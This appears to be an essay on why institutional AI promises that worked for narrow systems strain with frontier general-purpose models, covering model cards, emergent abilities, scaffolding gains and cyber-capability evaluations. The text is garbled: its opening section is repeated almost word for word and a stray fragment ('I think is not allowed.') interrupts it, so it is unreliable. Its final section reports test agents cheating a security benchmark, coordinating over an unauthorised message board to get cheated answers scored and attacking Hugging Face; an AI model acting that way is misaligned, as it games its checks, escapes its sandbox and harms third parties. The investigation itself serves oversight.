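# Extending Institutional AI Commitments to Frontier General-Purpose Models

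## What did institutions promise about narrower AI systems, and why could they keep those promises?

An institutional AI commitment is a public or binding statement by an organisation about what its AI will or will not do, or about how people will oversee it. Companies, governments and civil-society groups began to publish such statements in large numbers in the late 2010s, usually calling them "AI principles". *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (Benjamins, 2020) cites a comparison of more than thirty organisations, a public directory of over eighty, and an academic analysis of 84. The lists mostly agreed, with fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and human control recurring across them. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines listed seven requirements.

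Some organisations did more than list principles. Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company where Benjamins worked, adopted principles in 2018 that also covered its AI suppliers. Employees who designed or bought an AI system had to fill in a questionnaire about each principle. If the answers raised a problem, it went to a "Responsible AI Champion", then to a team of experts, and finally to the company's Responsible Business Office.

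Benjamins had in mind applications such as fraud detection, machine translation, face recognition and medical diagnosis. These are typically narrow systems, meaning AI systems built and tested for one defined task. Many institutions have since turned to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama. These models learn from very broad data and will attempt almost any task that a user can describe in ordinary language. They are also called foundation models, and those at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models.

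### Models, systems and who is responsible for them

An AI model differs from an AI system, though people often use the words interchangeably. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions and found the boundary blurred almost everywhere. They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the way those numbers fit together). They would define a system as the model plus everything else people need to use it, including an interface.

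The boundary between model and system matters because the fault can lie in either. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat over obscene material because it found that components they had added to the system led the model to produce it. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023. It banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the GPT-3.5 model, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The disclosures changed the system, but any personal data the model had absorbed may well have stayed in it.

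The EU's AI Act defines four more terms in *Article 3* (European Commission, as of May 2026). A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Its "performance" is its ability to achieve that purpose, which is a sensible definition for systems that have an intended purpose.

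For years, a hypothetical public benefits office used a tool that sorted each incoming claim into one of five categories: housing, disability, unemployment, childcare or pension. The office trained the tool itself on old claims, so it was both provider and deployer. This year it replaced the tool with an assistant that runs on a supplier's frontier model. The assistant still sorts claims, but it also summarises case files, drafts letters and answers claimants' questions. The supplier is the provider of the model. The office is the deployer of the assistant, and if it built the assistant on that model and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider of the system.

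Suppose the office's website has long carried three promises about its AI, unchanged since the office used its old tool: "we control what it says", "we know what it draws on" and "we answer for how it runs". Those promises were easy to keep because the old tool could give only five answers, had learned from one file of past claims, and ran on the office's own computers under a named manager.

### How real institutions worded these promises

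In its *AI Principles*, first published in 2018, Google made a promise similar to "we control what it says", namely that its AI technologies "will be subject to appropriate human direction and control". According to IAPP's *Google publishes AI principles and practices*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". But the promise about control is not very concrete, because an outsider who wanted to show that Google had broken it would first have to establish what "appropriate" meant.

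The same document also listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. These commitments were firmer, and outsiders could check them. Google deleted the list in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The replacement text, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". An institution can therefore withdraw a promise even when it is able to keep it.

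IBM's *Principles for Trust and Transparency* are an example of the promise "we know what it draws on." They commit IBM to make clear "the major sources of data and expertise" behind its systems' insights, along with the methods it used to train those systems. IBM applies this wording both to Watson, its older line of AI products, and to the newer watsonx. The word "major" allows IBM to leave out some sources, but a customer could at least ask for a list of the main ones.

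Governments tended to be more exact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as revised in April 2023, is close to a complete statement of "we answer for how it runs". It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a person, or a related assessment. The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the head of the department, is responsible. Before launch, that official must publish an assessment of the system's likely effects and set up tests for unintended bias in the data and the model. At the higher levels of impact, anyone denied a benefit by the system's decision must get a meaningful explanation. If a department buys proprietary software, the supplier must give it every released version to keep, and the government retains the right to test the software and give outside auditors access to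 it.

A promise like that applies to a kind of decision, whatever technology is used, which works well when each tool makes only one kind. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* only invites departments to comply voluntarily for systems outside the directive's scope, such as those that support policy decisions. An assistant like the benefits office's could be covered by the directive when it assesses a claim and fall outside it an hour later when it drafts a policy briefing. The government did treat generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) as something new. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists a separate guide on the subject from September 2023, less than five months after the directive's revision.

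The most detailed promises came with the models themselves. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model carry a one- or two-page document describing what it is for, what data went into it, and how often it goes wrong and for whom. The paper's first worked example was a model that detects smiles in photographs of faces. Its card lists modest intended uses, such as drawing cartoon smiles for fun, finding the smiling photographs in a collection, and describing pictures to blind people. The card also states that the model is "not suitable for emotion detection", because the people who labelled the training photographs judged how a face looked, not how the person felt.

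Mitchell and colleagues next report four error rates for the smile detector, all between 0.04 and 0.14, based on how often it calls an unsmiling face smiling or misses a smile. They then split the rates by age and gender. The share of "smiling" results that were wrong was highest for older men, and the detector missed a larger share of men's real smiles than women's. A buyer who read the card would know before paying to be careful about using the model on photographs of older men.

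### What made the promises checkable

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why this kind of document was possible. Their paper is a preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it argues from existing studies without a new experiment. They observe that public bodies keep asking for the same four assurances about AI: that it is accurate, that it is unbiased, that someone can explain its outputs, and that someone is accountable for them. They argue that the ordinary work of building a narrow system did much to provide all four, whether or not the builders cared about safety.

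Accuracy is the clearest case. To build its old tool, the benefits office had to define the task in advance and collect claims that caseworkers had already sorted by hand. Training reduced the gap between the tool's answers and the caseworkers', so building the tool also gave the office a way to measure its accuracy. If the office kept back 2,000 sorted claims for a test and the tool disagreed with the caseworkers on 120 of them, the error rate would be 6 percent, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. The office could also list every kind of mistake the tool could make. With five categories, there are 25 combinations of true category and answer, and 20 of them are wrong. If sending a disability claim to the pensions desk does the most harm, the office can look up how often that happens.

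Once there is an error rate, anyone can break it down by group. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 test claims came from people writing in a second language, and 36 of the 120 errors were on their claims. Their error rate is 12 percent, against roughly 5 percent for everyone else. The office can measure this bias, check whether the training claims included too few from such people, add more, and test again.

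Explanation was harder, because a trained model is a large set of numbers that do not correspond to rules a person could read. But there are workable substitutes. The office can change one detail of a claim and see whether the answer changes. It is reasonable for a claim to move out of housing when the word "landlord" is deleted, but if changing the postcode has the same effect, the tool has learned something it shouldn't have, and the office has found this out before launch. The office can also choose a type of model simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish.

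The office could be accountable because the tool did so little. It assigned each claim a category, and a caseworker did everything after that. When a claim was mishandled, the office could say exactly what the software had contributed and who had acted on it.

Relins and Birks add two reasons that go beyond the features of any single tool. First, evidence built up around each application, because the task stayed the same from place to place. Research on face matching in one police force was informative about face matching in the next. Second, narrow systems were slow and expensive to build, so an institution had few of them, and auditors and regulators had a chance of keeping up.

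All of these promises depend on someone having fixed the task. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, rests on the same premise. Its criteria for a good AI application depend heavily on the context of use, so assessors first profile what the application does and where. Software that screens job applications, for example, needs different tests from software that inspects car bodies.

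### Checkable promises that institutions broke anyway

Narrow systems still failed often, and sometimes badly. Relins and Birks concede this about criminal justice, citing studies of face recognition and the prediction of reoffending.

Mitchell and colleagues recount how Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, among others. The vendors could have tested for this before selling the systems by counting errors on a set of labelled photographs. Yet Mitchell and colleagues note that systematic errors of this kind came to light only after the models were in use. The model card for their own smile detector gives no error rates by race or skin type, because the public dataset they used had no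 such labels.

Their other example is a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on text containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and users noticed. Its developers worked on the problem, and by the fifth version the scores were much more even. The benefit of a checkable promise is roughly that outsiders can demonstrate a failure with figures and the developer can later show that it has improved, though the promise doesn't prevent the failure.

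The dispute over predicting reoffending shows a different kind of limit. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that software used across the United States to predict future crimes was biased against Black people. The software's makers responded with a paper arguing that it met other standards of fairness. Both sides had numbers to support them because, as Mitchell and colleagues explain, different error rates correspond to different definitions of fairness. No test can determine which definition an institution should care about. Still, both sides were arguing about known quantities, which makes this a much better argument to have than the one that follows.

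### What happens to the four assurances with a general-purpose model

Relins and Birks argue that each assurance fails when the system is built on a general-purpose model. I'll consider the strongest version of the assurance about accuracy.

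## What did institutions promise about narrower AI systems, and why could they keep those promises?

An institutional AI commitment is a public or binding statement by an organisation about what its AI will or will not do, or how people will oversee it. Companies, governments and civil-society groups began publishing many such statements in the late 2010s, usually called "AI principles". *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (Benjamins, 2020) cites a comparison covering more than thirty organisations, a public directory with over eighty, and an academic analysis of 84. The lists mostly agreed, with fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and human control recurring across them. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines set out seven requirements.

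Some organisations did more than list principles. Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms company where Benjamins worked, adopted principles in 2018 that also covered its AI suppliers. Employees who designed or bought an AI system had to fill in a questionnaire about each principle. If the answers raised a problem, it went to a "Responsible AI Champion", then to a team of experts, and finally to the company's Responsible Business Office.

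Benjamins had in mind applications such as fraud detection, machine translation, face recognition and medical diagnosis. These are typically narrow systems, built and tested for one defined task. Many institutions have since turned to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama, which learn from very broad data and will take on almost any task a user can describe in ordinary language. People also call them foundation models, and those at or near the highest capability of their time are frontier models.

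### Models, systems and who is responsible for them

A model and a system are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and found the boundary between the two ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the way those numbers fit together). A system is the model plus additional components, including an interface through which people use it.

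The boundary between model and system matters because blame can fall on either side of it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat over obscene material. It blamed them as developers of the system because it found that components outside the model had elicited the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind the GPT-3.5 model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the system, but any personal data the model had absorbed may well have stayed in it.

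Three more terms come from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives their definitions as of May 2026. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. The intended purpose of a system is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act also defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which makes sense as long as the system has an intended purpose.

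A hypothetical public benefits office had for years used a tool that sorted each incoming claim into one of five categories: housing, disability, unemployment, childcare or pension. The office trained the tool itself on old claims, so it was both provider and deployer. This year it replaced the tool with an assistant that runs on a supplier's frontier model. The assistant still sorts claims, but it also summarises case files, drafts letters and answers claimants' questions. The supplier is the provider of the model, and the office is the deployer of the assistant. If the office built the assistant on that model and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider of the system.

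Suppose the office's website still carries the same three promises about its AI as when the office used the old tool: "we control what it says", "we know what it draws on" and "we answer for how it runs". They were easy to keep then because the tool could give only five answers, had learned from one file of past claims, and ran on the office's own computers under a manager everyone could name.

### How real institutions worded these promises

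Google made a promise similar to "we control what it says" in its *AI Principles*, first published in 2018, which state that its AI technologies "will be subject to appropriate human direction and control". According to IAPP's *Google publishes AI principles and practices*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". But the promise about control is not very concrete, because an outsider would have to establish what "appropriate" meant before showing that Google had broken it.

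The same document made firmer commitments in a list of applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Outsiders had a better chance of checking these. Google deleted them in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The new wording, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". An institution can therefore withdraw a promise even when it is able to keep it.

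IBM's *Principles for Trust and Transparency* are an example of the promise "we know what it draws on." They commit the company to make clear "the major sources of data and expertise" behind its systems' insights, and the methods it used to train those systems. IBM applies this wording both to Watson, its older line of AI products, and to the newer watsonx. The word "major" gives IBM some discretion over which sources to disclose, but a customer could at least ask for the list.

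Public-sector rules could be more exact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as revised in April 2023, comes close to fully stating the promise "we answer for how it runs". It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a person, or a related assessment. The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the system, unless the head of the department names someone else. Before launch, that official must publish an assessment of the system's likely effects and set up tests for unintended bias in the data and the model. At the higher levels of impact, a department that refuses someone a benefit must give that person a meaningful explanation. If a department buys proprietary software, it must receive and keep every released version, and the government retains the right to test the software and allow outside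 audits.

A promise like that applies to a kind of decision, whatever technology is used to make it. This works well when one tool makes one kind of decision. For systems outside the directive's scope, such as those that support policy decisions, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* only invites departments to comply voluntarily. An assistant like the benefits office's could be covered by the directive when it assesses a claim but not when it drafts a policy briefing an hour later. Canada did recognize generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) as something new, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists a separate guide on it from September 2023, less than five months after the directive's revision.

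The most detailed promises came in documents released with the models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page document describing what it is for, what data went into it, and how often it goes wrong and for whom. One of the paper's worked examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs of faces. Its card lists modest intended uses: drawing cartoon smiles, finding the smiling photographs in a collection, and giving details to people who are blind. The card also describes the model as "not suitable for emotion detection", because the people who labelled the photographs judged how a face looked, not how the person felt.

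Mitchell and colleagues next report four error rates for the smile detector, all between 0.04 and 0.14, based on how often it calls an unsmiling face smiling or misses a smile. They also split the rates by age and gender. The detector's "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole. A buyer who read the card would know before paying to be careful about using the model on photographs of older men.

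### What made the promises checkable

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why this kind of document was possible. Their paper is a preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, and it argues from other people's studies without an experiment of its own. They observe that public bodies keep asking for the same four assurances about AI: that it is accurate, that it is free of bias, that someone can explain its outputs, and that someone is accountable for them. They claim that the ordinary work of building a narrow system made it possible to determine whether each was true, whether or not the builders thought of that work as safety work.

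Accuracy is the clearest case. To build its old tool, the benefits office had to define the task and collect claims that caseworkers had already sorted by hand. Training meant reducing the gap between the tool's answers and the caseworkers', so the office needed a way to measure the tool's accuracy in order to build it. Suppose it held back 2,000 sorted claims for a test, and the tool's answers differed from the caseworkers' on 120 of them. The error rate is 6 percent, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. The office can also list every kind of mistake the tool could make. With five categories, there are 25 combinations of true category and tool's answer, and 20 of them are mistakes. If sending a disability claim to the pensions desk does the most harm, the office can look up how often that happens.

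Once there is an error rate, anyone can break it down by group. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 test claims came from people writing in a second language, and 36 of the 120 errors were on their claims. Their error rate is 12 percent, compared with roughly 5 percent for everyone else. This measures the bias, and the office can then check whether the training claims included too few from such people, add more if so, and test again.

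Explaining answers was harder, because a trained model consists of numbers that don't correspond to rules a person could read. But there are workable substitutes. The office can change one detail in a claim and see whether the answer changes. It is fine if deleting the word "landlord" moves a claim out of housing, but if changing the postcode does, the tool has probably learned something it shouldn't have, and the office has found out before launch. The office can also choose a type of model simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish.

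The tool's limited role made accountability possible. It produced a category, and a caseworker did everything after that. When a claim went wrong, the office could establish exactly what the tool had contributed and who had acted on it.

Relins and Birks add two circumstances that did not depend on any single tool. First, each application involved the same task wherever it was used, so a body of evidence built up around it. Researchers who studied face matching in one place, for example, learned something about face matching in the next. Second, narrow systems were slow and expensive to build, so there were few enough of them that auditors and regulators had a chance of keeping up.

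These promises all depend on someone having specified the task. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) start from the same premise in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Because what counts as quality depends heavily on the context of use, the catalogue opens with a profile of what the application does and where it is used. For example, software that screens job applications needs different tests from software that inspects car bodies.

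### Checkable promises that institutions broke anyway

Narrow systems failed often, and sometimes badly. Relins and Birks concede that the record in criminal justice shows this, and they cite studies of face recognition and of predicting reoffending.

Mitchell and colleagues recount how Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, among others. The vendors could have run that test before selling the systems, since it required only labelled photographs and a count of the errors. Yet errors of this kind came to light only after the models were in use. Similarly, the smile detector's card gives no error rates by race or skin type, because the public dataset behind it had no such labels.

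Mitchell and colleagues' other example is a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on text containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and some users noticed. Its developers worked on the problem, and by the fifth version the scores were more even. Roughly, a checkable promise lets outsiders demonstrate a failure with figures and lets the developer later demonstrate the repair, though it doesn't prevent the failure.

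The dispute over software that predicts reoffending went less smoothly. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2016 that one such program was biased against Black people. Its makers responded with a paper arguing that it met other standards of fairness. Both sides had figures, but different error rates correspond to different definitions of fairness, and no test can settle which definition an institution should care about.

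### What happens to the four assurances with a general-purpose model

Relins and Birks argue that each assurance fails when a system rests on a general-purpose model. For example, suppose the benefits office's new assistant drafts a letter to someone whose housing claim has failed. It is hard to define accuracy for this letter, because every sentence can be true while the letter omits the deadline for appeal. The letter could be written well or badly in countless ways, so nobody can list every possible mistake, and reasonable caseworkers would disagree about which drafts to pass. Relins and Birks treat this as a measurement problem, because you have to be able to specify something before you can measure it. They cite a 2025 study by Rein on computer code with automatic tests, which should be the easy case. The study found that code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use.

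I think is not allowed.

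## Why do general-purpose models gain abilities nobody planned?

The benefits office trained its old tool to sort claims. The new assistant can sort them too, though probably nobody at the supplier set out to build a tool for that. The supplier trained a model to predict text, and in the process the model gained the ability to sort claims, along with many other abilities that nobody has listed in full.

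### How predicting text leads to other abilities

A developer first collects a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the amount for leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. The model takes in a stretch of this text and gives every possible next token a probability. Software then calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, and if it was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next stretch. Developers call this stage pretraining, and the model's only task during it is to predict the next token.

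But the text is full of other tasks. Suppose it includes a guide to housing benefit, which explains that a tenant with a rent of £640 and an allowance of £515 must pay the remaining £125. A model that has only learned which words tend to go together can predict that an amount comes next, but it has to spread its probability over hundreds of amounts. If it can also subtract, it can put nearly all the probability on the right amount and get a lower loss. Training therefore pushes the parameters towards subtraction, even though nobody set out to teach it. It also pushes them towards translation wherever the same text appears in two languages, and towards finding bugs wherever one programmer has posted faulty code and another has replied with the correction.

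Memorising answers also lowers the loss, and models do some of that. But memorising doesn't help with a sum that appears only once, so a method that works on any sum lowers the loss more.

Users then need a way to reach these abilities. One way is few-shot prompting. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the method that OpenAI's GPT-3 made popular. The user types a few examples of a task with their answers, adds a new case, and lets the model continue the text. The office could paste in five old claims with their categories and then a sixth claim, and the most likely next words would be the sixth claim's category. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers usually go on to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as instructions paired with good replies. Users can then ask for a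 task without giving examples.

Wei and colleagues point out that pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks people reach in this way, and that "we likely do not know the full scope" of them. Developers can forecast the loss fairly well. As Caputo explains, it falls reliably as they add data and computation, which is one reason some laws use the amount of training computation as a trigger. But the loss is an average over trillions of tokens, very few of which depend on subtraction, so a developer can predict it closely without knowing whether the next model will be able to subtract.

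### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers call such abilities "emergent", and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of the word. Some researchers mean only that nobody explicitly trained the model for the ability. Others mean that performance jumps as models get bigger, a claim that started a long dispute.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is an example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8 percent, but one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 abilities that fit their definition.

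They also describe a case in which GPT-3's developers misjudged what a bigger model of broadly the same kind could do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that its architecture or the way they had trained it was to blame. But Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, once Google scaled it to 540 billion parameters.

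*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. For example, suppose the assistant writes a letter for the benefits office containing ten facts, such as the claimant's name, the amount and the deadline for appeal, and a caseworker can send it only if all ten are right. If the assistant gets each fact right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole letter is right is p^10.

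| Chance that one fact is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If the supplier's successive models move down this table, the average number of wrong facts falls gradually, from four to two to one. But caseworkers who count only the letters they can send will find the assistant useless at first and then, after a seemingly small improvement, able to do most of the job.

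Schaeffer and colleagues generalize this by assuming that the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so the loss shrinks smoothly as the model grows. Because the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting one token right is p = e^(−loss). A task that requires L correct tokens then succeeds with probability of about p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). As the model grows, the probability of success can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls gradually. They concede that tokens are not really independent, as this calculation assumes, but the curves still look much like the published ones.

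"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used GPT-3 and closely related models, which were given two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The ability seemed to jump when only fully correct answers earned credit, but it improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions, so the paper also used many more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Many of the claimed cases of sudden improvement had come from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases there.

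This explanation doesn't account for every jump. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to judge arithmetic, because answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one mistake even though the answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two sets of multiple-choice exams, using scores that give credit for partial confidence in the right answer. Even so, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain point, and then improved.

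Berti and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Zhao and others, who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, with different random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't, and the chance of being in the first group rose smoothly with size. If the same holds for very large models, a developer who can afford only one big training run doesn't know beforehand whether its model will learn a given task. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump on any of them. On some of the harder tests, the largest models did worse.

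All-or-nothing scoring probably explains most of the early examples, but some jumps are real. The distinction hardly matters to the benefits office, which needs all ten facts to be correct. If the deadline is wrong, a claimant can miss the appeal even when the other nine facts are right.

The smooth curves offer some hope of prediction. If the office had counted wrong facts per letter from the start, it could have seen the improvement coming. But it can only keep such a count for tasks that someone has already thought of.

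### Gains that arrive after training

A model can also become more capable after its developer finishes training it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements "non-model gains" because they don't come from a better underlying model. It describes three main sources: more computation when the model answers, better software around the model, and access to restricted data or equipment.

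The ten-fact letter shows how large such a gain can be. Suppose the assistant gets each fact right with probability 0.90, so that 35 percent of its letters are fit to send. The office then adds software that checks each fact against the case file and lets the model try once more if the check fails. If the check catches every mistake and the second try is as likely to be right as the first, a fact is wrong only when both tries fail, which happens 1 percent of the time. The share of letters fit to send rises from 35 to 90 percent without any change to the model. In practice the gain would be smaller, because checks miss some mistakes and models often repeat their mistakes.

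Goemans and colleagues call the benefit of more computation "inference gain". In one of their examples, the small model Qwen3-4B matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers had it generate and combine many attempts at an answer. This complicates any rule that treats small or older models as harmless, particularly when anyone can download those models.

"Systems gain" comes from elaborate instructions and from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. (An agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction.) Google develops its own models, but outsiders have also built systems that find vulnerabilities.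 Good scaffolding can cost much less than pretraining, and once somebody publishes the design, anyone can copy it.

"Asset gain" is harder to estimate. A government might combine a model with classified data the developer has never seen, and the developer can't test the result. Hospitals and benefits offices also hold sensitive records, although Goemans and colleagues focus mainly on national security. They also expect gains from putting models in robots and from models that keep learning during use.

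The underlying model still limits what scaffolding can achieve. Most of the impressive scaffolding demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and the same tools would achieve much less with a weak one. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that better scaffolding lets more people reach a given level of capability, even if the highest level doesn't change. That seems right. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a developer has an interest in arguing that cloud companies and the firms that build on its models should share the work of managing risk. However, they do say that such measures should supplement model testing, not replace it.

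The benefits office can therefore create an unplanned ability itself. A model with no connection to the payments system can only write about payments. If the office connects the model to that system so that it can look up balances, and the connection also allows changes, the model can alter what people receive.

### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose language model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before such models became widely available.

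According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Outsiders can't confirm this without access to the training data. But it is plausible, because most security holes are bugs, and a model that gets much better at finding and fixing bugs should also get better at finding the ones an attacker could use.

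The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the skill independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network, built by AISI, in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

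Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the results were still improving when the budget ran out. This is another example of inference gain, since a tester with a smaller budget would have reported a less capable model. However, no defenders were watching the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

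Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the earlier version's 3 in 10 would mean it succeeded at each step about 96 percent of the time, and 6 in 10 would mean about 98 percent. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then be enough to double the rate of complete takeovers. With only ten attempts per version, though, some of the difference may be luck.

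AISI had been tracking the growth of this ability since 2023, so it was not a complete surprise, but its speed was harder to predict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, AISI had revised this to 4.7 months. If models can complete a one-hour task today, then in a year they could complete tasks of a little under three hours by the first estimate and nearly six hours by the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

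Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of security benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair point about the danger, but it doesn't make the ability easier to plan for. If two companies reached a similar level at about the same time, the skill probably isn't peculiar to one training run.

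### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to work out what the agents had done. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

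OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on a computer security test called ExploitGym. Each agent was in a separate sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep it away from the other agents and the outside world. The short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then used an unauthorised message board to work together for days on getting the scoring software to accept the cheated answers.

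noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives more of the investigators' figures. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The apparent motive was to learn how the scoring software worked. The investigators also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so even the record of what the agents had done was partly unreliable. OpenAI published a report of its own on the same day, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed everything.

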